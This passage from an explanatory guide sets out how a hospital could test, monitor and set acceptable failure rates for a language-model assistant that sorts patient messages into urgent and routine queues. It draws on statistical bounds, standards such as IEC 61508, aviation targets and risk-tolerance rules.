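Each altered message should differ from its original only in the feature under test, making the two what the ISO/IEC draft calls a minimal pair. Clinicians have to confirm this because a small change of wording can change the medical facts. Adding "I'm sure it's nothing, but" before "I've had crushing chest pain for an hour" doesn't make the message less urgent. Replacing "crushing chest pain" with "a bit of an ache" describes a different symptom, so the correct label may change.

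Two clinicians should label the altered messages independently, without seeing the originals or the assistant's answers. If they agree on a label that differs from the original message's, the tester can use the altered message as a directional test, in which the assistant's label should change too. If they disagree, the tester should report the message separately as ambiguous, and the assistant may be right to hand it to a nurse.

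Two clinicians who each label all 2,400 messages, at one minute per message, would need 80 hours in total. A hospital that can't spare that time could check a random sample, plus every message in which the change affected a number, a negation or the name of a medicine.

### Test the whole system

Patients deal with a system that includes the web form, the instructions in the prompt, the model, the program that reads the model's reply, and the two queues. If the form cuts messages off at 2,000 characters, a symptom described after that point never reaches the model. Testers should submit messages through a copy of the real form and check which queue each one reaches. They should also simulate timeouts and unreadable replies from the model, to confirm that the affected patients' messages go to a nurse.

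Testing the parts separately and multiplying their success rates can miss some typical design errors, because such models usually assume the parts interact as the designer planned (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

A system can also be robust by detecting a problem and handing control to a person. The ISO/IEC draft accepts such organisational measures, and the tester then measures how reliably the system does both. For the hospital, the tester counts how many messages about children the assistant passes to a nurse and how many it labels anyway.

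### Report subgroups and the worst case

A test's average result depends on which patients it includes. Suppose the assistant misses 1% of urgent messages from patients under 65 and 5% from older patients. A test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 3%, but a clinic where 80% of urgent messages come from older patients would have a miss rate of 4.2%. If the test reports each group separately, any clinic can work out its own rate.

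The hospital should also report the stressor and the subgroup with the worst results, and the number of messages behind each result. The worst of many small groups will often look bad by chance. If the true miss rate is 1% in each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 urgent messages from each, there is an 85% chance that at least one group will have a measured miss rate of 4% or more. Testing that group again with new messages will show whether the problem is real.

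### Fix the pass criteria and keep a hidden set

Once people have seen a result, they can usually think of a reason to accept it. The ISO/IEC draft therefore requires organisations to set and justify a threshold before the assessment. The hospital might decide on these criteria, with numbers that depend on how much risk it will accept:

- With 95% confidence, the assistant misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages, both unaltered and under each moderate stressor.
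- It gives an urgent label to no more than 10% of routine messages.
- Every message goes to a nurse when the model fails to reply.

Before anyone starts adjusting the prompt, the hospital should set aside part of the test and give it to someone outside the development team. Otherwise the developers will fix the failures they have seen, and the score will rise more than the assistant improves. All versions of a message, and all messages from the same patient, should stay in the same part of the test.

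A hidden set also reduces the risk of contamination, as long as the model's provider doesn't train on the messages it receives. NIST has a programme that similarly evaluates models on blind data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that process both images and text.

### Test again after updates, and monitor the system in use

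The hospital should rerun the test whenever the provider changes the model, a developer edits the prompt or the web form changes. The ISO/IEC draft recommends checking robustness again even after a move to different hardware or to less precise arithmetic, which companies often use to make models cheaper to run. Each rerun should include some new messages, because developers gradually learn what is in the old set.

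Monitoring is meant to find problems that the test missed, but this is hard because a missed urgent message looks like any other message in the routine queue. If the assistant misses 1% of 50 urgent messages a day, one lands in the routine queue every two days, among roughly 900 others a day. If nurses reread a random 50 messages from that queue each day, they would find a missed one about once every five weeks, or about once every four days if the miss rate rose to 10%.

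Random checks therefore detect a large deterioration fairly quickly but are slow to detect a small one. The hospital can also review every message labelled routine whose sender contacted it again or went to an emergency department within two days. This would find more of the serious misses, but it can't give an unbiased miss rate because it leaves out patients who recovered or went elsewhere.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring were only beginning to emerge. They list six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects. A hospital that watched only for server failures would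 overlook a rising miss rate and nurses who had stopped questioning the labels.

### How many clean cases are enough

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

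*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to statistics papers from 1934 and 1983. The table shows what they mean for the hospital, which receives 50 urgent messages a day.

| Miss rate to rule out | Urgent messages needed, with no misses | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 6 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.6 years |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | About 3 million | 164 years |

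Only urgent messages count towards this bound, because the assistant can't miss an urgent message when it reads a routine one. If a hospital tested 299 messages from its usual mix, about 15 would be urgent, and catching all 15 would rule out only miss rates above 18%. To make the same claim about older patients separately, the hospital would need to test 299 urgent messages from them.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good systems. An assistant that misses 0.1% of urgent messages, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still fail the 299-message test 26% of the time. The hospital can instead use 628 messages and allow up to two misses. Passing this test supports the same claim with the same confidence, and the good assistant would fail only about 3% of the time. But the hospital has to choose the number of messages and permitted misses beforehand. If it extends the test each time the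 assistant fails, it no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

Repeated attempts at the test cause a similar problem. An assistant that misses exactly 1% of urgent messages has a 5% chance of passing the 299-message test. If developers make ten versions that are no better and test each on new messages, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

### Why variants are not new cases

It is cheaper to write ten versions of a message than to find ten new messages, but the versions provide less information. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too. With m messages, k variants of each and a correlation of r between the results for variants of the same message, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information is roughly:

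effective number of cases = m × k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If results for variants of the same message have a correlation of 0.5, testing 100 messages in 10 variants each is equivalent to testing about 182 independent cases (1,000 ÷ 5.5). If none of the 1,000 tests fails, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.6%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent cases would give. Adding more variants of the same 100 messages would hardly help, because the total could never exceed the equivalent of 200 independent cases. Using 200 messages in five variants each takes the same number of tests and is equivalent to about 333 independent cases.

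The correlation has to be estimated from a pilot test, and it can vary between stressors. Repeated runs of the same message are also correlated. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated runs as independent makes results look more certain than they are.

The hospital wants to know how the model will perform on future messages, but its test contains only a sample of messages. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a statistical guide called AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in a test from "generalized accuracy" on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because another sample of questions could have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

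### Compare the same messages with and without the stressor

Suppose the assistant labels 450 of 500 urgent messages correctly, and 430 after a tester adds typing errors, a drop of 4 percentage points. If the tester treats the two results as though they came from different messages, the margin of error is also about 4 points, so the true drop could be zero.

A paired comparison looks at each message twice. Suppose 30 messages went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The other 460 say nothing about the effect of the typing errors, so the uncertainty comes only from the 40 that changed:

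standard error = √(losses + gains − (losses − gains)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(40 − 0.8) ÷ 500 ≈ 1.25 points

The margin of error is now about 2.5 points, so the true drop is probably between 1.5 and 6.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it needs no additional questions.

The pass rule should use the upper end of that range. If the hospital tolerates a drop of 5 points, the measured drop of 4 is within the limit, but the true drop could well be 6. The ISO/IEC draft calls a system robust if the measured drop is below the threshold, without allowing for chance, so a fragile system could pass a small test by luck. Similarly, finding no significant effect in a small test doesn't show that a stressor is harmless.

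A power calculation done before testing shows how large the test must be. If typing errors change the result on 10% of messages, a test needs about 870 messages for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop in accuracy. Detecting a 1-point drop would take about 7,800.

### Testing many stressors at once

If a tester examines 20 harmless stressors in independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A common correction is Holm's method, in which the tester sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the stressors reported as harmful.

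The same problem arises when comparing models, since six models form 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six open models on 1,497 exam questions. Claims about which model was better held up only when the analysis compared the models' answers question by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

A hospital that requires its assistant to pass under every stressor doesn't need such a correction to protect patients. An assistant that misses more than 1% of urgent messages under any one stressor has at most a 5% chance of passing that stressor's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. But good assistants can fail too. If an assistant misses 0.1% of urgent messages under each of 20 stressors, and each stressor gets its own 299 messages with no misses allowed, it has a 0.3% chance of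 passing all 20 tests. With 628 messages and up to two misses allowed for each stressor, its chance is 59%. A hospital that applies this rule to many stressors therefore needs a large test for each one, or even good assistants will rarely pass.

### The limits of testing for rare failures

Some uses require failure rates far below what a hospital could test for. Aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

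Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In one set of test records that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

They also calculated what a clean record implies for someone with no other information about the system. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without a failure is:

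t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of operation without a failure give only an even chance that the next thousand will also be free of failures. A good development process adds only limited confidence. If a supplier's previous eight products all met their targets, similar reasoning gives a 90% chance that the next one will, which is far too low for a system that must almost never fail.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. A message sorter is one such system, because a computer could process years of messages in a few days. But someone has to know the correct labels, and Butler and Finelli recognised that this limits how fast testing can go. If the clinicians who label the messages get one in 200 wrong, they will make more mistakes than an assistant that fails once in 1,000.

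Very low failure rates are easiest to measure where a program can generate both the question and the answer. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) did this with school arithmetic problems and estimated failure rates over a million versions of each. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would miss. Nobody can generate a million patient messages with labels that are certain to be correct.

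Researchers have also found ways to estimate rare failures with fewer runs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift computation towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) push a model towards a failure until it becomes common enough to measure, then use those measurements to estimate the original rate. For versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, they estimated rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled answers, whereas direct testing could require hundreds of thousands.

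These methods need information from inside the model, which a hospital using a commercial service may not have. Their accuracy also needs checking, because *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that one group of estimators tends to overestimate rare failure rates. Even an efficient method can't reveal a kind of message that nobody thought to include.

### Other evidence, restricted use and staged release

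None of this sets one numerical limit for all software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had taken such a limit from their earlier paper, and said it was absurd to think the same limits apply to every system. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Organisations that need more assurance than testing can give have three main options.

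#### Other evidence

A hospital can add evidence from similar systems, expert review or earlier use. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study how to make cautious claims from an expert's judgement. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the assistant misses at most 0.1% of urgent messages. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the assistant misses every urgent message. The chance of missing the next one is then at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the expert is wrong, so claiming a lower miss rate with the same confidence would hardly reduce it.

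Evidence from one setting also loses value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of self-driving vehicles that starts from 80% confidence in the system. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, and further scenarios from the old setting would make little difference. A hospital that moves its assistant to a new clinic will probably need new test cases.

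#### Restricted use

The hospital can arrange its work so that the assistant doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms.

The hospital's separate mechanism could be a simple rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" to the urgent queue, whatever the assistant decides. If the assistant misses 1% of urgent messages, the rule misses 10%, and their failures are independent, both will miss 0.1%. Their failures probably aren't independent, because a message that describes chest pain in unusual words is hard for both. If the rule fails on half the messages that the assistant misses, both will miss 0.5%. The hospital therefore has to measure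 how often both fail on the same message. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 language models and found that different models often fail on the same questions, so the hospital would also have to measure shared failures if it used a second language model as the check.

#### Staged release

In a staged release, the system starts with few users and gains more as evidence builds. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept some uncertainty at release if the expected safety is already acceptable and the developer can rely on feedback to reduce the uncertainty quickly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version called "confidence bootstrapping", in which failure-free use supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead.

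The hospital could begin by having the assistant label messages while nurses still read all of them promptly. It could then use Littlewood and Strigini's formula to help decide how fast to expand the assistant's role. After 300 urgent messages without a miss, and with no other evidence, the chance of no misses in the next 300 is 50%, while the chance of none in the next 30 is 91%. Small steps are safer only if the hospital finds out about misses before taking the next step. Once nurses stop reading the routine queue promptly, the record may look clean only because nobody has checked those messages.

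Staged release also exposes some patients to a risk that nobody has fully measured. Littlewood and Strigini treat whether to accept that risk as a social and political decision that technical evidence cannot settle.

### How official guidance compares

The ISO/IEC draft is the closest match to the procedure above. It belongs to the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, which include language models, and it covers a system's whole life, from choosing the stressors to a final assessment at retirement. Another part of the series, 24029-2, covers formal methods, which can mathematically guarantee that a network behaves as specified within a defined set of inputs. These methods require an exact specification of the expected response, and nobody can write one for every way a patient might describe chest pain. The draft's statistical methods give no such guarantee, but they can be used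 on a message sorter.

NIST's main guide to testing language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2, draft, January 2026), covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. It focuses on what models can do, but many of its practices also apply to robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, along with reworded prompts, deliberately introduced software faults, and reports of the worst results and how severe the failures were.

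Nine countries and the European Union do similar work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and much of their advice builds on NIST's draft. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, use power analysis, consider keeping questions private and check automatic graders against human judgement. It doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results, the two things the hospital needs most.

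| Document | Status | Most useful for | What the hospital must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, December 2025 | Stressors, thresholds, combinations and retesting | Sample sizes and an allowance for chance |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Stressors and failures specific to its use |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published February 2026 | Margins of error | A test that represents its own messages |
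| NIST AI 800-4 | Published March 2026 | Deciding what to monitor | Methods for finding missed urgent messages |
| International Network's best practice | Published July 2026 | Checking whether an existing test suits its purpose | A test of its own |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | Planning an assessment around an organisation's own goals | Numerical pass criteria |

The newest of these, AI 200-2, fits the hospital's situation better than NIST's advice on benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. NIST has also tried tests that go beyond fixed questions. Its ARIA pilot combined experts' annotations with feedback from people who tried the systems, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. People playing worried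 patients could test the message sorter with wordings that are in neither the old records nor a list of hazards.

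## How risk tolerance sets an acceptable failure rate

Tests can estimate how often a model fails, but the body responsible for a given use must decide the highest rate it will accept for each kind of failure. This tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm the body will tolerate and how many cases would end in harm if the model got them wrong.

### From a limit on harm to a failure rate

Suppose a clinic, smaller than the hospital in the last section, receives 100,000 messages a year. If its assistant mishandles one of the most critical 1%, a patient comes to severe harm. Nobody checks the assistant's labels, and the clinic will accept an average of one severe harm a year:

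tolerable failure rate = tolerated harms ÷ critical messages = 1 ÷ (100,000 × 1%) = 0.1%

This limit covers only the 1,000 critical messages, so the clinic needs a separate one for false alarms.

Now suppose 10% of the critical messages are stressed, for example because the patient spells badly or buries the main symptom.

| Critical messages | Number a year | Failure rate | Severe harms a year |
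|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 900 | 0.05% | 0.45 |
| Stressed | 100 | 2% | 2.00 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.245% | 2.45 |

In use, the assistant causes about two and a half times the tolerated harm, although in a test on clean messages alone it would appear to fail only half as often as the limit allows. Stressed messages account for 82% of the harm, and even a perfect record on clean messages would leave two severe harms a year. To meet the limit, the clinic could reduce the failure rate on stressed messages from 2% to 0.55%, or their share of all messages from 10% to about 2.6%.

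The clinic should also decide whether its yearly limit on harms is an average or a cap. If harms occur independently, a clinic that averages one a year will have none in 37% of years and two or more in 26%. To have a 95% chance of a harm-free year, the clinic would need a failure rate of about 0.005%, a twentieth of the original limit.

### Four rules for what is acceptable

The clinic has not yet justified tolerating one harm a year rather than none or five. Organisations use at least four rules to justify such limits, and these rules can lead to different limits for the same system.

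In this made-up example, nurses who sort the messages by hand mishandle 0.2% of the critical ones, which causes two severe harms a year. Delays while messages wait for a nurse cause another three, which the assistant would prevent by sorting messages immediately. A new web form with a separate box for the main symptom would cost $30,000 a year. It would cut the assistant's failure rate on stressed messages to 0.5%, reducing the harms it causes from 2.45 to 0.95 a year.

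| Rule | What the clinic compares | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | The assistant's harms with the limit of 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Present human practice | The assistant's harms with the 2 from nurses' sorting mistakes | Fails | Passes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The cost of each further precaution with the harm it would prevent | Fails, because the form is cheap | Passes if no other precaution is worth its cost |
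| Benefit against risk | The assistant's harms with all 5 it would replace | Passes | Passes |

A fixed ceiling on the failure rate is the easiest rule to check, and a developer can't argue it away after seeing the results. But it doesn't account for what the system would replace. It would rule out an assistant that causes half as many severe harms as the old form it would replace.

Comparing a system with present human practice avoids some of that waste, because even an imperfect system helps patients if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. The main objection is that the human failure rate is often unknown. A clinic that has never counted its nurses' mistakes would have to count them before making the comparison. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adds that a human baseline is hard to set because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently.

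A baseline can also drift. If the clinic accepts any new system whose failure rate is at most 10% higher than that of the system it replaces, five replacements could raise the failure rate by 61%. Developers of the most advanced models face a similar problem with "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises their use of it as inconsistent, and contrasts it with older industries, which judge systems against set criteria and a stable baseline.

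The rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The new form costs $20,000 for each severe harm it prevents, so the rule would require the clinic to adopt it even if the assistant already met the ceiling. This is an advantage over a ceiling alone, which gives nobody a reason to reduce risk further once it is met. But applying the rule requires someone to put a price on harm, and that is often the organisation that would pay for the precaution.

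Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines this rule with a ceiling. Its guidance treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as generally intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the organisation must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The clinic could do the same, with a ceiling of one severe harm a year.

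Medicine has good reason to weigh benefit against risk, because a dangerous treatment may be the best choice for a patient with a deadly disease. ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, gives no numerical limit. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and reduces any risk that exceeds them. It may argue that the benefits outweigh a risk only if the risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable. A manufacturer following this procedure with the old form could not yet count preventing the three harms through faster sorting as a benefit that outweighs the risk, because improving the form is practicable.

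The main objection to this rule is that benefits and harms can fall on different people. Patients who write clearly would get faster care, while those who spell badly would bear most of the new risk. Benefits are also easy to overestimate before a system is in use, particularly for the company that sells it.

### Numerical targets in older industries

#### IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC 61508, 2010) sets the best-known numerical targets for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level limits failures per demand, meaning each time the system has to act, for systems that may sit idle for years, and dangerous failures per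 hour for systems that act frequently or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

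Each band includes its lower figure but not its upper one. The testing company Intertek (2026) reproduces the bands from the 2010 edition of the standard, and they match those in an earlier draft, IEC (1997). Summaries sometimes misstate the bands. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, describe SIL 4 as a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. In the standard, SIL 4 starts just below 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 100,000 is the lowest chance of failure per demand that anyone may claim for a single system.

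The hourly column is the better comparison for the clinic, because the assistant handles nearly three critical messages a day. One severe harm a year is one in 8,760 hours, which is more than 11 times too frequent even for SIL 1. In the other column, the clinic's limit of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, would look like the strict end of SIL 2. The comparison is only an illustration, because the standard excludes medical equipment that complies with a separate series, IEC 60601. The standard also leaves it to each industry's technical committees to specify which level a particular use needs.

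Engineers seldom measure directly whether software meets these target figures. They can estimate how fast hardware wears out, but software fails because of design mistakes, and the IEC accepts that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". The IEC lets a developer claim to have met the target if the system meets all the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling design faults.

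#### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets lower target rates for aircraft failures with worse effects. A "major" failure, which might injure passengers, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a small number of people, and about once in a billion hours for a "catastrophic" one, which causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

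The last figure goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s and the rules that followed:

1. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours.
2. It roughly estimated that failures of the aircraft's systems caused 10% of these accidents, and reasoned that a new aircraft should have fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours.
3. It assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. Each could then occur once in a billion hours.

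One in a billion is therefore the share allotted to a single type of failure, and the FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. A manufacturer also can't comply through calculation alone. The rules generally don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a low calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

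Engineers usually reach such a low figure by designing a system to fail only if several parts fail at once. If two independent parts each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can calculate this rate without observing a billion hours of flight, but the calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently.

### Whether these targets suit language models

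#### Failures that are not independent

The clinic might add a second assistant with the same failure rates, so that a patient comes to harm only if both mishandle the message. If their failures are otherwise independent, both will fail on 0.04% of the stressed messages and almost none of the clean ones, which makes 0.004% of critical messages overall. This is nearly seven times the 0.0006% obtained by multiplying 0.245% by 0.245%, because that calculation ignores the fact that both assistants fail more often on stressed messages.

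Real models probably have more in common than that, since different models often failed the same questions in Humanity's First Exam. The IEC's 1997 draft lets engineers treat two systems as independent if they use totally different approaches and types of equipment, share no parts or test procedures whose failure could affect both, and are physically separate. Two language models would rarely meet those conditions. The draft allows an exception if an analysis shows joint failures are rare enough.

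#### One model, many users

If 300 similar clinics use the same assistant and each tolerates one severe harm a year, that adds up to 300 a year nationwide. A health authority that would accept only ten would need a failure rate of about 0.0033%, a thirtieth of the rate each clinic chose.

The FAA's target for catastrophic failures covers a whole fleet. It wants them to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the working life of all aircraft of a given type. A health authority could likewise set a national limit on failures and divide it among the clinics.

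Dividing the limit controls the average but does not prevent many harms from happening at once. If a faulty update raised the failure rate on critical messages to 2% in all 300 clinics for a week, it would cause about 115 severe harms. If the provider tried the update in ten clinics first and found the fault within a week, it would cause about four. A target for a widely used model should therefore limit the harm from a single fault as well as the yearly average.

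#### Severity without a clear limit

Aircraft engineers can list a system's functions and work out what happens if each one fails. This is harder for a chatbot, which can give many kinds of bad advice to many kinds of people. The same wrong dose is more dangerous for a parent than for a pharmacist, who would probably notice it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that people may also disagree about what counts as a failure, since an acceptable tone for an email depends partly on what the user wants. It also distinguishes the probability of failure, the rate of a specified event and the expected severity, any of which could be given a target.

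Narrowing the task removes much of this difficulty. The clinic's assistant can only choose between two queues, so clinicians can work out the worst result of each mistake. Agents can take many more actions, and for them Rabanser and colleagues treat safety violations as hard constraints and leave them out of the overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a good average score.

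#### Changing use

If the share of stressed messages at the clinic doubles to 20%, the overall failure rate rises from 0.245% to 0.44%, although the model hasn't changed. Reliability engineers account for such changes by describing the expected mix of inputs in an operational profile and weighting the failure rate for each type of input by how often it occurs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to language models. The clinic's table is a very simple example, and the clinic can recalculate the overall failure rate whenever the mix changes. The method still depends on someone noticing the change, and it has no failure rate for a type of message that nobody has tested.

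#### Good development practice as evidence

When nobody can measure software's failure rate, the IEC relies on careful development instead. This is the hardest part of its approach to transfer to language models. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), following rigorous techniques is not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An engineer can trace a rule in ordinary software back to a requirement and check it, but when a language model overlooks chest pain in the last line of a long message, there is no written rule to trace.

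The remaining option is to count failures in tests and in use. A limit of 0.1% is demanding but can be checked this way, since about 3,000 critical messages without a failure would support it. There is no comparable way to show that a language model meets a limit of one in a billion. A clinic can therefore derive a target the way the older industries do, but to get close to their strictest figures it would need safeguards that don't depend on the model.

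### Who sets the tolerance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST tells organisations to follow any limits already set by law or their industry and, where there are none, to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. It does call for development and deployment to stop safely if the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring. NIST also acknowledges that the framework may not yet be usable in contexts where nobody has settled how to specify a tolerance. It is now revising the framework.

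There is a good case for this flexibility. The same language model may suggest recipes and sort emergency messages, and no single failure rate could suit both tasks. A clinic also knows more than a national agency about its patients and about what happens when a message goes to the wrong queue.

The organisation that chooses the limit may not be the one that suffers the resulting harm. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, but also notes that any remaining risk directly affects users and communities. If the clinic accepts one severe harm a year, it saves on staff costs while a patient suffers the harm.

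*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) takes the opposite position from NIST, arguing that engineers and self-certifying companies cannot legitimately choose the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. It calls for public deliberation to set the rate and for standards bodies such as IEEE and ISO to turn it into enforceable technical rules. It found that, as of April 2026, no major jurisdiction had made such a decision and nearly all AI standards were about process.

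*Bounding the Black Box* cites aviation's one-in-a-billion target as a precedent, but notes that setting a target for AI is harder. The British aviation authority could start from a known accident rate, whereas uses such as emergency triage have, according to the paper, neither an accident record nor an agreement on how many failures are acceptable. Health services could start by recording how often staff who sort messages by hand make mistakes that lead to severe harm. This would not settle what is acceptable, but it would at least give the public a baseline to compare a model with.

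Developers of the most advanced models mostly set their own limits and seldom express them as rates of harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they more often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A threshold might concern how much a model helps with cyberattacks, without stating how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. *Open Problems* also cites recent proposals to tie these thresholds to numerical levels of risk and to models of specific scenarios.

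*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 4% for how it sets its risk tolerance. The company rules out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and promises to reduce risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. The review recommends stating a maximum, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. It acknowledges that the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but argues that the company operates with some tolerance anyway and should state it.

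A health authority could set a public limit, such as allowing assistants to mishandle at most 0.1% of critical messages, and each clinic could work out what that requires for its own patients. If the assistant fails on 0.05% of clean messages, its failure rate on stressed messages can be at most 0.55% in a clinic where 10% of critical messages are stressed, and about 0.22% where 30% are. The authority would have to define severe harm the same way for every clinic, and each clinic would have to measure how its own patients write.

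## How human oversight changes the acceptable failure rate

The clinic's limit of 0.1% assumes that nobody checks the assistant's labels. If a nurse reads each message and corrects some of the wrong labels in time, only the errors that the nurse misses can harm patients. The share of errors that a reviewer catches before they do harm is the detection rate:

severe harms = critical messages × failure rate × (1 − detection rate)

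The clinic receives 1,000 critical messages a year and tolerates at most one severe harm from them, so its tolerable failure rate is 0.1% ÷ (1 − detection rate).

| Detection rate | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 65% | 0.29% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |

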